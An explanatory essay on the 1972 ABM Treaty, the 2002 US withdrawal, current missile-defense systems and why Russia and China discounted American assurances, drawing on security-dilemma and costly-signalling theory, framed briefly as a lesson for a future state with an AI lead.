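# US missile defense after the ABM Treaty: why Russia and China rejected American assurances, and what this suggests about AI

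## The ABM Treaty, the American withdrawal and the weapons in dispute

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defenses against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw, and it did so in June 2002. American officials said then, and for years afterwards, that the new defenses were meant for small hostile states such as North Korea and Iran and posed no threat to Russia or China. They later said much the same about a program of fast non-nuclear strike weapons. Russia and China came to treat both programs as threats to their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both have since built new nuclear weapons, though analysts dispute how much the American programs contributed to that. The episode is also relevant to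 artificial intelligence, because a state with a large lead in the technology may one day want to persuade its nuclear rivals that it will leave their arsenals alone.

### Why two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, made this the center of American strategy. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) called it "assured destruction" and distinguished it from a first-strike capability, which he defined as the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not merely to shoot first. If both sides have a second-strike capability, neither gains by attacking, because retaliation would destroy the attacker's own society.

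McNamara wanted the United States to have many more weapons than it would need to deliver in retaliation. American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. If a surprise attack destroyed four-fifths of the alert weapons, about 440 would remain.

A missile shield need not stop a full-scale attack to matter, since the side that owns it might strike first and use the shield only against the weapons that survive. McNamara's figures, with the roles reversed, illustrate this. The 440 surviving weapons would be enough, but if the attacker's shield stopped half of them, only 220 would get through and the margin would be gone. A cautious planner on the receiving end would want more missiles before the other side finished its shield.

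McNamara had already made this case in late 1966, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He argued that Moscow needed a deterrent for the same reasons Washington did and would enlarge its force to restore it, after which "we would be no better off than we were before." The United States was itself responding this way to the defense the Soviets had begun building around Moscow. The adjustments McNamara listed included the Poseidon submarine missile and the Minuteman III, which would carry three independently aimed warheads. The Pentagon had also spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on decoys and other means of getting past a defense. In a public speech, which the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he called this pattern an "action-reaction phenomenon."

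In the same speech McNamara asked whether the Soviet Union was trying to acquire a first-strike capability, and said he thought not. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would maintain its retaliatory forces whatever Soviet intentions were. It would have been odd to expect the Soviet Union to build less because it trusted American intentions, when McNamara was not prepared to do the same.

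Even McNamara, who made the case against missile defenses, rejected only one of the five purposes his memorandum named for them, protecting cities from a heavy Soviet attack. A limited system costing about $4 billion might hold American deaths from a Chinese attack with 75 missiles below two million, and perhaps to zero if China had no more than 25. It could also guard against accidental launches, discourage nuclear blackmail and protect some American missile silos. As a by-product, it would reduce deaths from a Soviet attack for as long as Moscow did not react. After 2002, Russia and China would object to this same by-product, that a defense sized for a small enemy also reduces the damage a large one could do.

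Others disliked the idea that mutual vulnerability keeps countries safe. President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 in the hope of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete," a phrase that the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) repeats. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, called safety through mutual vulnerability a "grim theory." Their objection is a strong one, because mutual vulnerability does not protect a country from an enemy that is reckless or launches by mistake. That is a reason to want a shield, but it does not answer McNamara's point about how a large rival would respond to one.

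### What the treaty banned and allowed

The two governments wrote McNamara's reasoning into the preamble of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), where they called limits on defenses "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms." Each promised not to defend its whole territory against strategic missiles and not to provide "a base for such a defense."

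The treaty exempted two sites on each side from that ban. One could protect the capital and the other a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 kilometers. Each site had to fit inside a circle with a radius of 150 kilometers and could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming missiles or warheads. A protocol of July 1974 cut the allowance to one site each and let each side switch once from one location to the other. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States put its interceptors near Grand Forks, North Dakota. It activated the site in October 1975 and shut it down within months because it cost too much for the little protection it gave, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

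Other articles closed off ways around the numbers:

- Neither side could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.
- Launchers could not fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly.
- Neither side could give other missiles or radars, such as those for air defense, the ability to counter strategic missiles, or test them in that role.
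- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward.
- Neither side could transfer ABM systems to other states or deploy them abroad.

Research, laboratory work and tests of fixed land-based systems stayed legal, with up to fifteen launchers at test ranges.

The treaty also limited radars. It allowed six radar complexes at the capital, each no more than three kilometers across, and two large radars and eighteen smaller ones at the silo field. These limits were meant to guard against breakout, the rapid growth of a small permitted system into a large one. Interceptors can be built fairly quickly and out of sight in a factory, but a large radar takes years to build, and satellites can watch the construction. A large radar in a prohibited location would therefore have given the other side years of warning that a nationwide defense was coming.

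Each side used its own satellites and similar means to check that the other was complying with the treaty, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide what it was meant to detect. The two sides took disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met at least twice a year.

Two features of the treaty's text mattered later. First, it did not limit theater defenses, those against short- and medium-range missiles, but it also did not define the boundary between theater and strategic defenses. The United States and Russia signed an agreement on the boundary in 1997, and Russia ratified it in 2000, but no president sent it to the US Senate. Second, although the treaty was "of unlimited duration," either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme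 interests." The withdrawing party had to state what the events were, but it did not need anyone else's agreement.

### How a long-range missile flies, and where interceptors would meet it

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight of an ICBM into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn and leave a bright plume that satellites can see. In midcourse, the engines have stopped, and the warhead coasts through space along with the spent final stage, loose parts and any decoys. Midcourse lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and lasts less than a minute. A terminal interceptor must therefore be based close to whatever it protects, so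 the main American efforts to defend the whole country focus on intercepting missiles in the earlier phases.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system now deployed to protect the continental United States against ICBMs. It has 40 interceptors in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and four at Vandenberg in California. Satellites and forward radars detect a launch within about a minute. Larger radars then track the cloud of objects that the missile releases, and operators fire one or more interceptors toward a predicted meeting point. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle about 1.4 meters long, which uses an infrared sensor to find the object it identifies as the warhead, then steers into its path and destroys it by collision. Identifying the warhead is the hardest part, because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in a vacuum, and the objects come into the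 kill vehicle's view only about a minute before impact. Lockheed Martin is developing a successor, the Next Generation Interceptor. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported that motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

SM-3 interceptors also work in midcourse. The United States deploys them on Navy ships and at land sites in Romania and Poland. The system began as a defense of aircraft carrier groups against short- to intermediate-range missiles, and the ABM Treaty did not limit defenses of that kind. The newest version, the SM-3 IIA, is faster, and in November 2020 one destroyed a target of ICBM range near Hawaii. The American Physical Society stresses that the test took place under highly favorable conditions, and that neither the interceptors nor their sensors were designed to stop ICBMs.

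Space-based interceptors would attack in the boost phase, before the missile has released its warheads and decoys. Land- and sea-based interceptors mostly cannot reach a missile in time because launch sites deep inside Russia or China are too far from anywhere the United States could station them. Satellites in low orbit pass over these sites, but each is within range only briefly, so the defender needs a great many.

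Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, set out the calculation. The time available for an intercept is the missile's burn time minus the release time, the seconds the defender spends on detecting the launch, judging it a threat and assigning an interceptor. That time multiplied by the interceptor's speed gives its reach. Russia's road-mobile Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. With a release time of 45 seconds, and an interceptor speed of 4 kilometers per second, which Stein and colleagues consider the most feasible, the calculation runs:

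(186 − 45) seconds × 4 km/s ≈ 560 km

A circle of that radius covers about a million square kilometers, roughly one five-hundredth of the Earth's surface. By this crude estimate, about 500 interceptors must be in orbit to have one within reach of a given launch site at any given moment, and stopping a second missile fired from the same place at the same time would take another 500. Stein and colleagues use a fuller model, which also accounts for latitude and the size of the launch area, and estimate that several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors would be needed, depending on the threat. About a fifth would need replacing every year as satellites fell out of orbit or failed.

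No such constellation exists yet, but it is a central part of Golden Dome, the program President Trump ordered in January 2025. The first flight demonstrations are due in 2027, according to Jamison (2026), *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

All three systems would have run into the 1972 treaty, for different reasons.

| System | Where it engages | Where it stands now | Treaty rule in its way |
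|---|---|---|---|
| GMD | Midcourse | 44 interceptors in Alaska and California | No defense of the national territory; no sites outside the permitted area |
| SM-3, if used against ICBMs | Midcourse | Ships; land sites in Romania and Poland | No sea-based systems; no deployment abroad; no strategic role for other missiles |
| Space-based interceptors | Boost | In development | No space-based systems |

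GMD was incompatible with the ABM Treaty because of where its interceptors are based and how much territory they cover, not because of how many there are. Its 44 interceptors are fewer than half the number the treaty allowed at a single site.

The offensive program in the dispute is Conventional Prompt Global Strike (CPGS), the US effort to hit distant targets with non-nuclear weapons in about an hour. Russian and Chinese strategists feared the United States might use it for counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Such attacks would leave fewer missiles for US defenses to stop.

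### From the 1999 Act to the first interceptors

- **July 22, 1999.** President Clinton signed the U.S. Congress' *National Missile Defense Act of 1999*. It made it national policy to deploy, "as soon as is technologically possible," a defense against "limited ballistic missile attack." The Arms Control Association reported Clinton's insistence that he had not yet decided to deploy anything, and that he would weigh the technology, the threat, the cost and the effect on arms control.
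- **December 13, 2001.** Bush gave Russia formal notice of withdrawal.
- **June 13, 2002.** The withdrawal took effect. Construction crews broke ground in Alaska a few days later, on work that the treaty had banned, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.
- **2004.** The first GMD interceptors went into their silos in Alaska, to meet a deadline that Bush had set. The Pentagon had exempted the program from its usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it.

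The treaty's exit clause required "extraordinary events," which the United States described in general terms in its diplomatic note, reprinted by the Arms Control Association in *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. It said that states and non-state groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown themselves ready to use them against the United States, and that a number of states were developing long-range missiles. Joseph Biden, then a senator, doubted that this met the treaty's standard. But he conceded that the legal argument was unlikely to stop the president, as Boese recounts in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*.

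### From a limit to an assurance

In arms control, a limit is a restriction on numbers, types or locations that the other side can check. An assurance is a statement that a capability will not be used against the other side, and it does not itself restrict anything. The ABM Treaty consisted mostly of limits. It allowed at most 100 interceptors, confined them to an area with a radius of 150 kilometers, and banned whole classes of weapon. The Soviet Union could check for violations by satellite without needing permission.

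In place of the treaty, the United States offered assurances that the defenses were meant for rogue states and that its withdrawal would not harm Russian security. Bush also repeated a pledge to cut American strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, but this put no ceiling on interceptors. Nor did the 1999 Act, which used the word "limited" to describe the attack the system should be able to stop and gave no figure for the system itself. Congress could also amend the Act without consulting Moscow. China, which had never been a party to the treaty, lost the benefit of a limit that it had not helped negotiate and had no right to enforce.

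The treaty also depended on each side's continued willingness to keep it, since either could withdraw on six months' notice, and Bush's withdrawal showed how little the exit clause required. The treaty protected each side mainly by delaying the other. While it was in force, neither side could build the radars or test the sea- and space-based weapons that a nationwide defense would need, so a state that withdrew would still have had years of visible work ahead of it.

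Russia could still see much of what the United States was building after the withdrawal. Its satellites could count silos in Alaska in 2004 about as well as Soviet satellites had counted them in North Dakota in 1975. But the two countries no longer had an agreed limit, so Moscow could not call any number of silos a violation.

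## What Washington promised in 2001 and 2002, and the first replies

Without an agreed numerical limit, Russia and China had to judge the new defenses by what they could see and by what American officials told them. Those officials made three claims. The first, about intentions, was that the United States was building against rogue states and terrorists, not against Russia or China. The second, about capability, was that the defenses would be too weak to threaten Russia's deterrent. The third, about the future, was that Washington and Moscow were becoming partners, so the old nuclear balance between them would matter less. Any of these could be true while the others were false, and China had much less reason than Russia to accept the second.

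### Three claims in one assurance

Bush spoke mainly about intentions and the future. In his Rose Garden remarks of December 13, 2001 (White House, *President Discusses National Missile Defense*, 2001), he said that the greatest threats to the United States and Russia came "not from each other, or other big powers in the world," but from terrorists and rogue states. He also wanted a formal way to express a strategic relationship that would "last long beyond our individual administrations." Until they found one, the relationship depended largely on Bush and Putin, who would both eventually leave office.

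Bush gave no figures on capability and said only that he and Putin had agreed that the withdrawal would not undermine Russian security. In a briefing collected in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* (2001), Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Russians did not feel threatened because of "the size and quality of their strategic nuclear offensive capability" and because they understood what the United States planned to build. Russian planners could confirm the part about their own arsenal without trusting anyone, but American plans were harder to judge because they were not yet settled. Boese, in *U.S. Outlines Plans for Missile Defense Talks With China*, noted that officials spoke of stopping only handfuls of missiles while they explored interceptors and lasers on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

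According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*, the Clinton administration had supported the principles of the ABM Treaty and tried to convince Russia that the American system would remain too limited to threaten Russia's deterrent. The Bush administration favored more robust defenses and told Russia that it would not direct them against Russian forces. The emphasis had moved from the system's size to its purpose, and satellites can help check only the size.

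The diplomatic note that formally ended American participation was the only one of these texts with legal effect, and it promised the least. In it the United States called its relationship with Russia "cooperative rather than adversarial," but did not promise to keep the defenses small or confine them to the threats it cited. It said it would defend its territory, its forces abroad, and its friends and allies. When the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Bush spoke of "effective defenses against limited missile attacks" (White House, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2002), using "limited," as the 1999 Act had, to describe the attack rather than the defense.

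Bush had offered Putin slightly different terms in a call on November 8, five weeks before the announcement. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2001), declassified in 2025, records the offer. If Russia let the United States test without restrictions, the United States would share information and stay in the treaty "for a period of time." Otherwise, Bush would withdraw and begin testing after the six months' notice. Putin, who had suggested earlier in the call that the existing treaty should allow for "needed flexibility," said he would think about it.

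Putin later told the *Financial Times* that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only ways of leaving it together. Boese reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, conceded that most of the year had gone into looking for a basis for joint withdrawal. The memorandum shows that Bush offered a little more than that, though perhaps not much more from Moscow's point of view. Unrestricted testing would have kept the treaty in name but given up much of the delay that made it useful to Russia. Bush's firmest promise in the call was a personal one, that he would not embarrass Putin if they failed to agree.

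### Putin's answer

Putin replied on Russian television on the day of the announcement. Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, forwarded the text there in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001). In the UN translation, Putin called the American decision "mistaken" but said that it "does not create a threat to the national security of the Russian Federation." He explained that Russia and the United States, "as distinct from the other nuclear Powers," had each long possessed "an effective system for overcoming anti-missile defence." He also asked for a legal agreement on "radical, irreversible and verifiable" cuts, to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads on each side.

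Putin said that Russian missiles could get through, not that American intentions were harmless or that the defenses would stay small, so his position did not require him to believe Bush. In his *Financial Times* interview the same day, he also disputed the claim about intentions. He called the American rationale "unconvincing" because neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic ballistic missiles or were ever likely to have them. General Anatoly Kvashnin, chief of the Russian General Staff, similarly said that Russia could solve the military problem, but that the withdrawal would damage strategic stability and could lead to a new round of the arms race.

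American officials treated the reply as better news than it was. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed Putin's statement and agreed with him that the decision posed no threat to Russia, but left out his view that the decision was mistaken and his reason for feeling safe. Powell acknowledged to reporters that Putin did not approve. But he argued that a Russia that did not feel threatened had no reason to enter an expensive arms race, and cited Putin's readiness to cut warheads as the best evidence that it would not. That argument held as long as Russia remained confident that it could defeat American defenses, and the United States had made no commitment to keep them beatable.

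Putin's phrase about "the other nuclear Powers" mattered most for China, since Britain and France were American allies. By his account, what reassured Russia did not apply to China. Mikhail Kasyanov, the Russian prime minister, said more bluntly that Russia could be unconcerned, but "maybe other nations should be concerned."

### What Washington told China

China had some 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. On September 2, 2001, three months before the withdrawal, Sanger (2001), in *White House to Let China Build Up Its Nuclear Fleet*, reported that the Bush administration intended to tell China it did not object to Chinese plans for a larger missile force. A senior official added that the two countries might one day discuss resuming underground nuclear tests. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 04 September 2001* (2001), some officials thought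 this approach would help convince China that the shield was not meant to undercut its arsenal. Others, according to The Independent, considered a build-up inevitable, largely because China would want to be sure it could overwhelm the shield, and thought the United States might as well get something for accepting it.

The reports drew heavy criticism, and the administration spent the next few days disowning them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on September 2 that the United States would not offer to accept a nuclear build-up in exchange for Chinese acceptance of missile defense, but she did not say that it would oppose one. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2001), issued on September 4, said that the administration would not tell the Chinese it had no objection to a larger missile force, nor acquiesce in new Chinese nuclear tests. It would tell them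 that their modernization was "unnecessary" and bad for regional stability. Rumsfeld told a Senate hearing the next day that the suggestion of a trade was "simply not the case," VOA reported.

The administration had a fair point that China had begun modernizing years earlier and could not blame the whole effort on American defenses. Any president would also find it hard to publicly approve more missiles that could hit American cities. But the advantage of the reported idea was that China, with more missiles, could have judged for itself that they would get through, much as Russia did. The White House instead told China that the defenses posed no threat and that extra missiles were unnecessary, which was persuasive only if China trusted American intentions. It also said that only parties with hostile intent toward the United States had grounds to fear missile defense, which cannot have reassured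 a government that might one day fight the United States over Taiwan.

China's replies were about its own military capability. Zhu Bangzao, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China would need to "ensure the effectiveness of China's nuclear forces" if the United States built a missile defense. President Jiang Zemin had told *The New York Times* in August that China "would increase" its defense capability as the international situation developed.

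American officials took more care with China in December. Powell briefed the Chinese ambassador and telephoned the foreign minister the day before the announcement. He hoped the Chinese would conclude, as he said the Russians had, that the withdrawal was "not a threat against their strategic deterrence." Bush called Jiang on December 13 to say that neither the withdrawal nor the missile defense plans targeted China, and again offered a strategic dialogue, according to the Taipei Times (2001). The newspaper put the call shortly after the announcement, but Gill, in *Can China's Tolerance Last?*, put it a few hours before. Gill thought the timing mattered because advance notice gave Jiang the standing of a great-power leader whom Washington consults.

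### Why Beijing stayed quiet

China's reaction was milder than Russia's. According to the foreign ministry, Jiang stressed to Bush and Putin the importance of maintaining the international arms control regime and said China was ready to work for world peace and stability. Jiang did not call the decision a mistake. A ministry spokesman expressed regret and concern, and hoped Washington would consider the opinion of most nations. Two weeks earlier, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the treaty.

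China's public opposition to American missile defenses had quieted sharply by mid-2002. Roberts (2003), in *China and Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, described the years from 1999 to 2001 as a "full court press" in which Sha Zukang, China's chief arms control diplomat, used every conceivable argument against the defenses. When the treaty lapsed in June 2002, a Chinese spokesman expressed regret and hoped that the United States would act "prudently." Roberts attributed this near silence partly to resignation. China had counted on Russia to help block the withdrawal, and some Chinese experts spoke privately of a sell-out by Moscow.

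Gill, then at the Brookings Institution, gave more credit to American reassurance. The administration had stopped describing China as a "strategic competitor," put off a decision on selling advanced missile defenses to Taiwan, and consulted Chinese officials often. China was also preoccupied with other matters. It had joined the World Trade Organization two days before Bush's announcement, and its leaders were preparing for a change in the Communist Party leadership. Gill judged that Beijing appeared reassured for the near term on the political questions of what the program implied about American intentions toward China and commitments to Taiwan.

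Interviews from the following summer suggest that Chinese experts were not reassured about the weapons. Tompkins's *How U.S. Strategic Policy Is Changing China's Nuclear Plans* draws on more than 60 anonymous conversations with Chinese officials, officers, arms control experts and journalists. Very few of the scholars she interviewed believed the assurance that the system was not aimed at China. The scholars considered it at best a declared policy that Washington could reverse at will, and said any system Washington deployed would be able to intercept Chinese missiles whatever the policy was. Most based their analysis on the Clinton administration's plan for 100 interceptors, which they thought enough to negate China's deterrent. Against 20 to 24 missiles, that meant four or five interceptors for each one. Russia would have had 15 warheads for each interceptor even at the bottom of the range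 Putin had proposed.

Some of those interviewed had an interest in telling an outside researcher that American defenses would have consequences, so their predictions deserve some caution. Their reading of the assurance is harder to dismiss, because nobody disputed that the United States had accepted no limits on its future defenses. Their reading also fits Gill's finding that most Chinese strategists expected any working system to be years away and thought that more and better missiles could defeat it. China could therefore respond politely in 2002 and build more missiles later. Roberts likewise warned that Beijing's political acquiescence did not mean it would be passive.

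*Nuclear Threat Reduction and the Dynamics of Sino-U.S. Relations* (Yuan 2004) describes a more suspicious argument that also circulated. According to this argument, the planned defenses could not neutralize Russia's large arsenal. The rogue states did not yet have missiles that could reach the continental United States, and would not risk annihilation by firing first even if they did. That left China's small force as the only target that could explain the program.

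The argument has a gap, because a government may start building against a threat it expects in ten years, and a North Korean test of a long-range missile had alarmed Washington not long before. But the worry behind the argument applies even if Washington sincerely meant the shield for North Korea. Yuan quoted Li Bin, a Chinese missile defense analyst, who feared that a United States that trusted a first strike and a shield to cancel out China's retaliation "might become less cautious during any crisis involving China."

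### The Moscow Treaty, START II and the change of 2007

Many of the Chinese whom Tompkins interviewed also doubted that Russia's calm was sincere. They thought Putin was buying time and would renew his opposition later.

In the meantime Putin got part of what he had asked for. On May 24, 2002, about three weeks before the ABM Treaty lapsed, he and Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. Each country agreed to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The treaty gave legal form to the claim about a new relationship and set a real, though loose, limit. Putin had asked for irreversible and verifiable cuts, but the treaty had no verification mechanism of its own and let each side store the warheads it removed, so the United States could in principle put them back. The ceiling applied only from December 31, 2012, the day the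 treaty was due to expire. The treaty also covered only offensive weapons, so it did not limit the number of American interceptors.

Chinese experts disagreed about who had benefited from the treaty. Those in Beijing tended to dismiss it as symbolic, since Russia could not afford more than about 2,000 deployed warheads anyway. Those in Shanghai thought Putin had bargained skillfully from a weak position by trading acquiescence on the ABM Treaty for a formal agreement and a way out of START II.

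START II, a 1993 agreement between the United States and Russia, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it had never entered into force. Putin had implied in December that once the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was complete, Russia would regard START II as dead and have the right to deploy such missiles, though it might not do so. On June 14, 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Russia had little to lose by this, since it could not afford to replace the missiles that the ban would have eliminated. Keeping them also helped against the defenses that Putin had said did not worry him, because a missile with several warheads gives a midcourse defense several targets to find and hit. Even at its friendliest, Russia was keeping the means to overwhelm a shield rather than relying on Bush's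 assurances.

Russia began to reject the assurances openly and harshly in 2007, during the dispute over planned American sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. Transcripts that the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, obtained through a lawsuit show that the change surprised Bush. "I must confess I didn't realize the harshness of your reaction to the system," he told Putin that year, and added that this was his own fault. Putin had already called the system's stated purpose unconvincing on the day of the withdrawal, but by 2007 he was no longer confident that American defenses did not matter to Russia. When the two presidents met for the last time in office, at Sochi in 2008, Putin explained his objections to the European sites at length, and Bush listened but did not change his position. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as an answer to the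 end of the ABM Treaty (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

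## How a rival decides whether to believe an assurance

The Chinese scholars whom Tompkins interviewed in 2002 doubted both that the American assurance was sincere and that it would last. Even if Bush had been sincere, they would still have had reason to doubt that it would last. Political scientists distinguish uncertainty about what a government wants today from the difficulty of binding later governments. Evidence about the current government can reduce the first problem but helps much less with the second.

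### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of why peaceful states alarm one another. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, even when they all want only to keep what they have. One state buys arms because no higher authority will protect it. Its neighbor cannot be sure what the arms are for, and they would put it at a disadvantage in a war whatever their purpose, so it buys arms too. The first state knows it planned no attack, so when its neighbor arms, it concludes that the neighbor is hostile.

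Britain's navy was one of Jervis's examples. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Between the world wars Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis argued that the problem for Japan was what the British navy could do, whatever Britain wanted.

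Governments make this worse when they assume their good intentions are obvious. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth." On that reasoning, objecting to the treaty is evidence of guilt. The Bush White House reasoned the same way in 2001, when it said that only hostile parties had grounds to fear missile defense.

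The dilemma is milder when a state can buy weapons that are clearly useful only for defense. A country that relies on forts can protect itself without threatening its neighbors, and they can infer something about its aims from that choice. Jervis argued that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual labels. A weapon that protects cities counts as offensive because it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, while submarine missiles too inaccurate to destroy silos count as defensive. This is why some arms controllers opposed defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields.

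A nationwide missile shield is a poor way for a government to show it is harmless, because the United States would want one whether it was worried only about North Korea or hoped to escape Chinese retaliation.

Jervis also explained that a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see what the other side does, while a state that one mistake would ruin has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Russia's arsenal was many times larger than China's, which largely explains why Putin could call the withdrawal merely mistaken. Jervis's argument also suggests that making a rival less vulnerable can calm it. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. The reported American idea of accepting a larger Chinese force followed the same logic. Jervis acknowledged that a rival that feels safe is harder to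 coerce and may use its safety as cover for other things the United States dislikes.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it afterwards. Suppose the United States is either a limited-aims state, which wants protection from a few North Korean or Iranian missiles, or an advantage-seeking state, which wants to be able to strike a large rival first and intercept the missiles fired in retaliation. Both kinds of state would prefer that Russia and China stay calm and build few new missiles, so both have a reason to say that their defenses are limited. Russia and China therefore learn very little from hearing it.

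A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. The act must hurt a hostile state more than a state with limited aims, or a rival learns nothing from it. Spending a billion dollars would not show whether the United States had limited aims or sought an advantage, because the money is worth the same to it either way. Accepting a ceiling on interceptors might, because a United States with limited aims would give up weapons it did not plan to build, while one seeking an advantage would give up the purpose of the program.

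Andrew Kydd worked out when such signals succeed, in what Yoder and Haynes (2020) call the canonical model of the security dilemma. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, an untrustworthy state prefers the reverse, and neither side knows which kind it faces. Reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Some concessions are then large enough to deter an untrustworthy state from faking them but small enough that a trustworthy state will still risk them. If no concession meets both conditions, two trustworthy states can remain suspicious of each other.

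Sending these signals can also require sincere states to give up military capabilities they may need. Jervis suggested that the United States might give up some of its ability to hunt submarines, so that Moscow could feel sure of its own missile submarines. But the Navy also wanted that ability to protect shipping to Europe in a long war. A cap on interceptors has a similar drawback, because a government worried only about North Korea may need more interceptors if North Korea builds more missiles.

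A leader who breaks a public promise may lose support among voters, or find that other governments no longer believe the next one. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, are doubtful about the penalty from voters, because other researchers have questioned whether it is strong enough to make signals credible, but they give considerable weight to reputation.

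### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much more a rival can learn from an act than from a statement. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured the corresponding beliefs in Moscow or Beijing. Suppose a rival starts out 60% confident that American aims are limited. A limited-aims United States would always offer a verbal assurance, and an advantage-seeking one would offer it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the rival's confidence after hearing the assurance is

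(0.6 × 1.0) ÷ (0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 62.5%

Suppose the rival proposes a binding cap on interceptors. A United States with limited aims would accept it 80% of the time, and one seeking an advantage would accept it 10% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, the rival expects the United States to have limited aims in 60 and to be seeking an advantage in 40.

| What the rival observes | Limited-aims cases | Advantage-seeking cases | Confidence that aims are limited |
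|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal assurance | 60 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 62.5% |
| United States accepts the cap | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 92% |
| United States refuses the cap | 12 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 25% |
| United States refuses, and domestic politics would make a limited-aims state refuse 70% of the time | 42 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 54% |

The verbal assurance raises the rival's confidence by two and a half points, but silence would have reduced it to zero, because only the advantage-seeking state ever stays silent in this example. Governments therefore have good reason to keep issuing assurances even though hardly anyone finds them persuasive.

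The last row matters for the American case because a treaty limiting defenses needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and the 1997 agreement on theater defenses never reached the Senate. A well-informed Russian or Chinese official might reasonably have blamed Congress for an American refusal to accept a cap on defenses and concluded little about American aims. That official would have avoided a false alarm, but American defenses would still have had no cap.

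Besides revealing aims, the cap in this example binds a government seeking advantage as firmly as one with limited aims. A rival whose confidence stayed at 60% would therefore still be safer with a cap it could check.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

In the calculation the rival's only problem is ignorance. A commitment problem can remain when ignorance is gone. Cebul and colleagues trace the idea to work on the causes of war by James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006), in which a bargain fails because it would shift power so far that one side could not be held to it. The reasoning runs as follows:

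1. One state expects to be much stronger later than it is now.
2. Once it is stronger, it may gain by breaking a promise it makes today.
3. No court or police force can make it keep the promise.
4. Its rival can work this out in advance.
5. The rival therefore acts while it still can, usually by arming and in the extreme case by going to war.

Nobody in this sequence has lied or misjudged anyone, and the rival would still have a reason to arm even if each leader knew exactly what the other was thinking.

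American missile defenses fitted the pattern fairly well. The force in Alaska was small but could grow, and new Russian or Chinese missiles take years to develop and deploy, so a government that waited until the shield was dangerous might respond too late. Even if Bush described his own intentions truthfully, he could not control those of later presidents. Jervis argued that leaders in general, however committed to the existing order, cannot bind their successors to it. He noted that inspections relieve immediate worries and provide warning, as the ABM Treaty's radar rules had, though they do not remove the problem.

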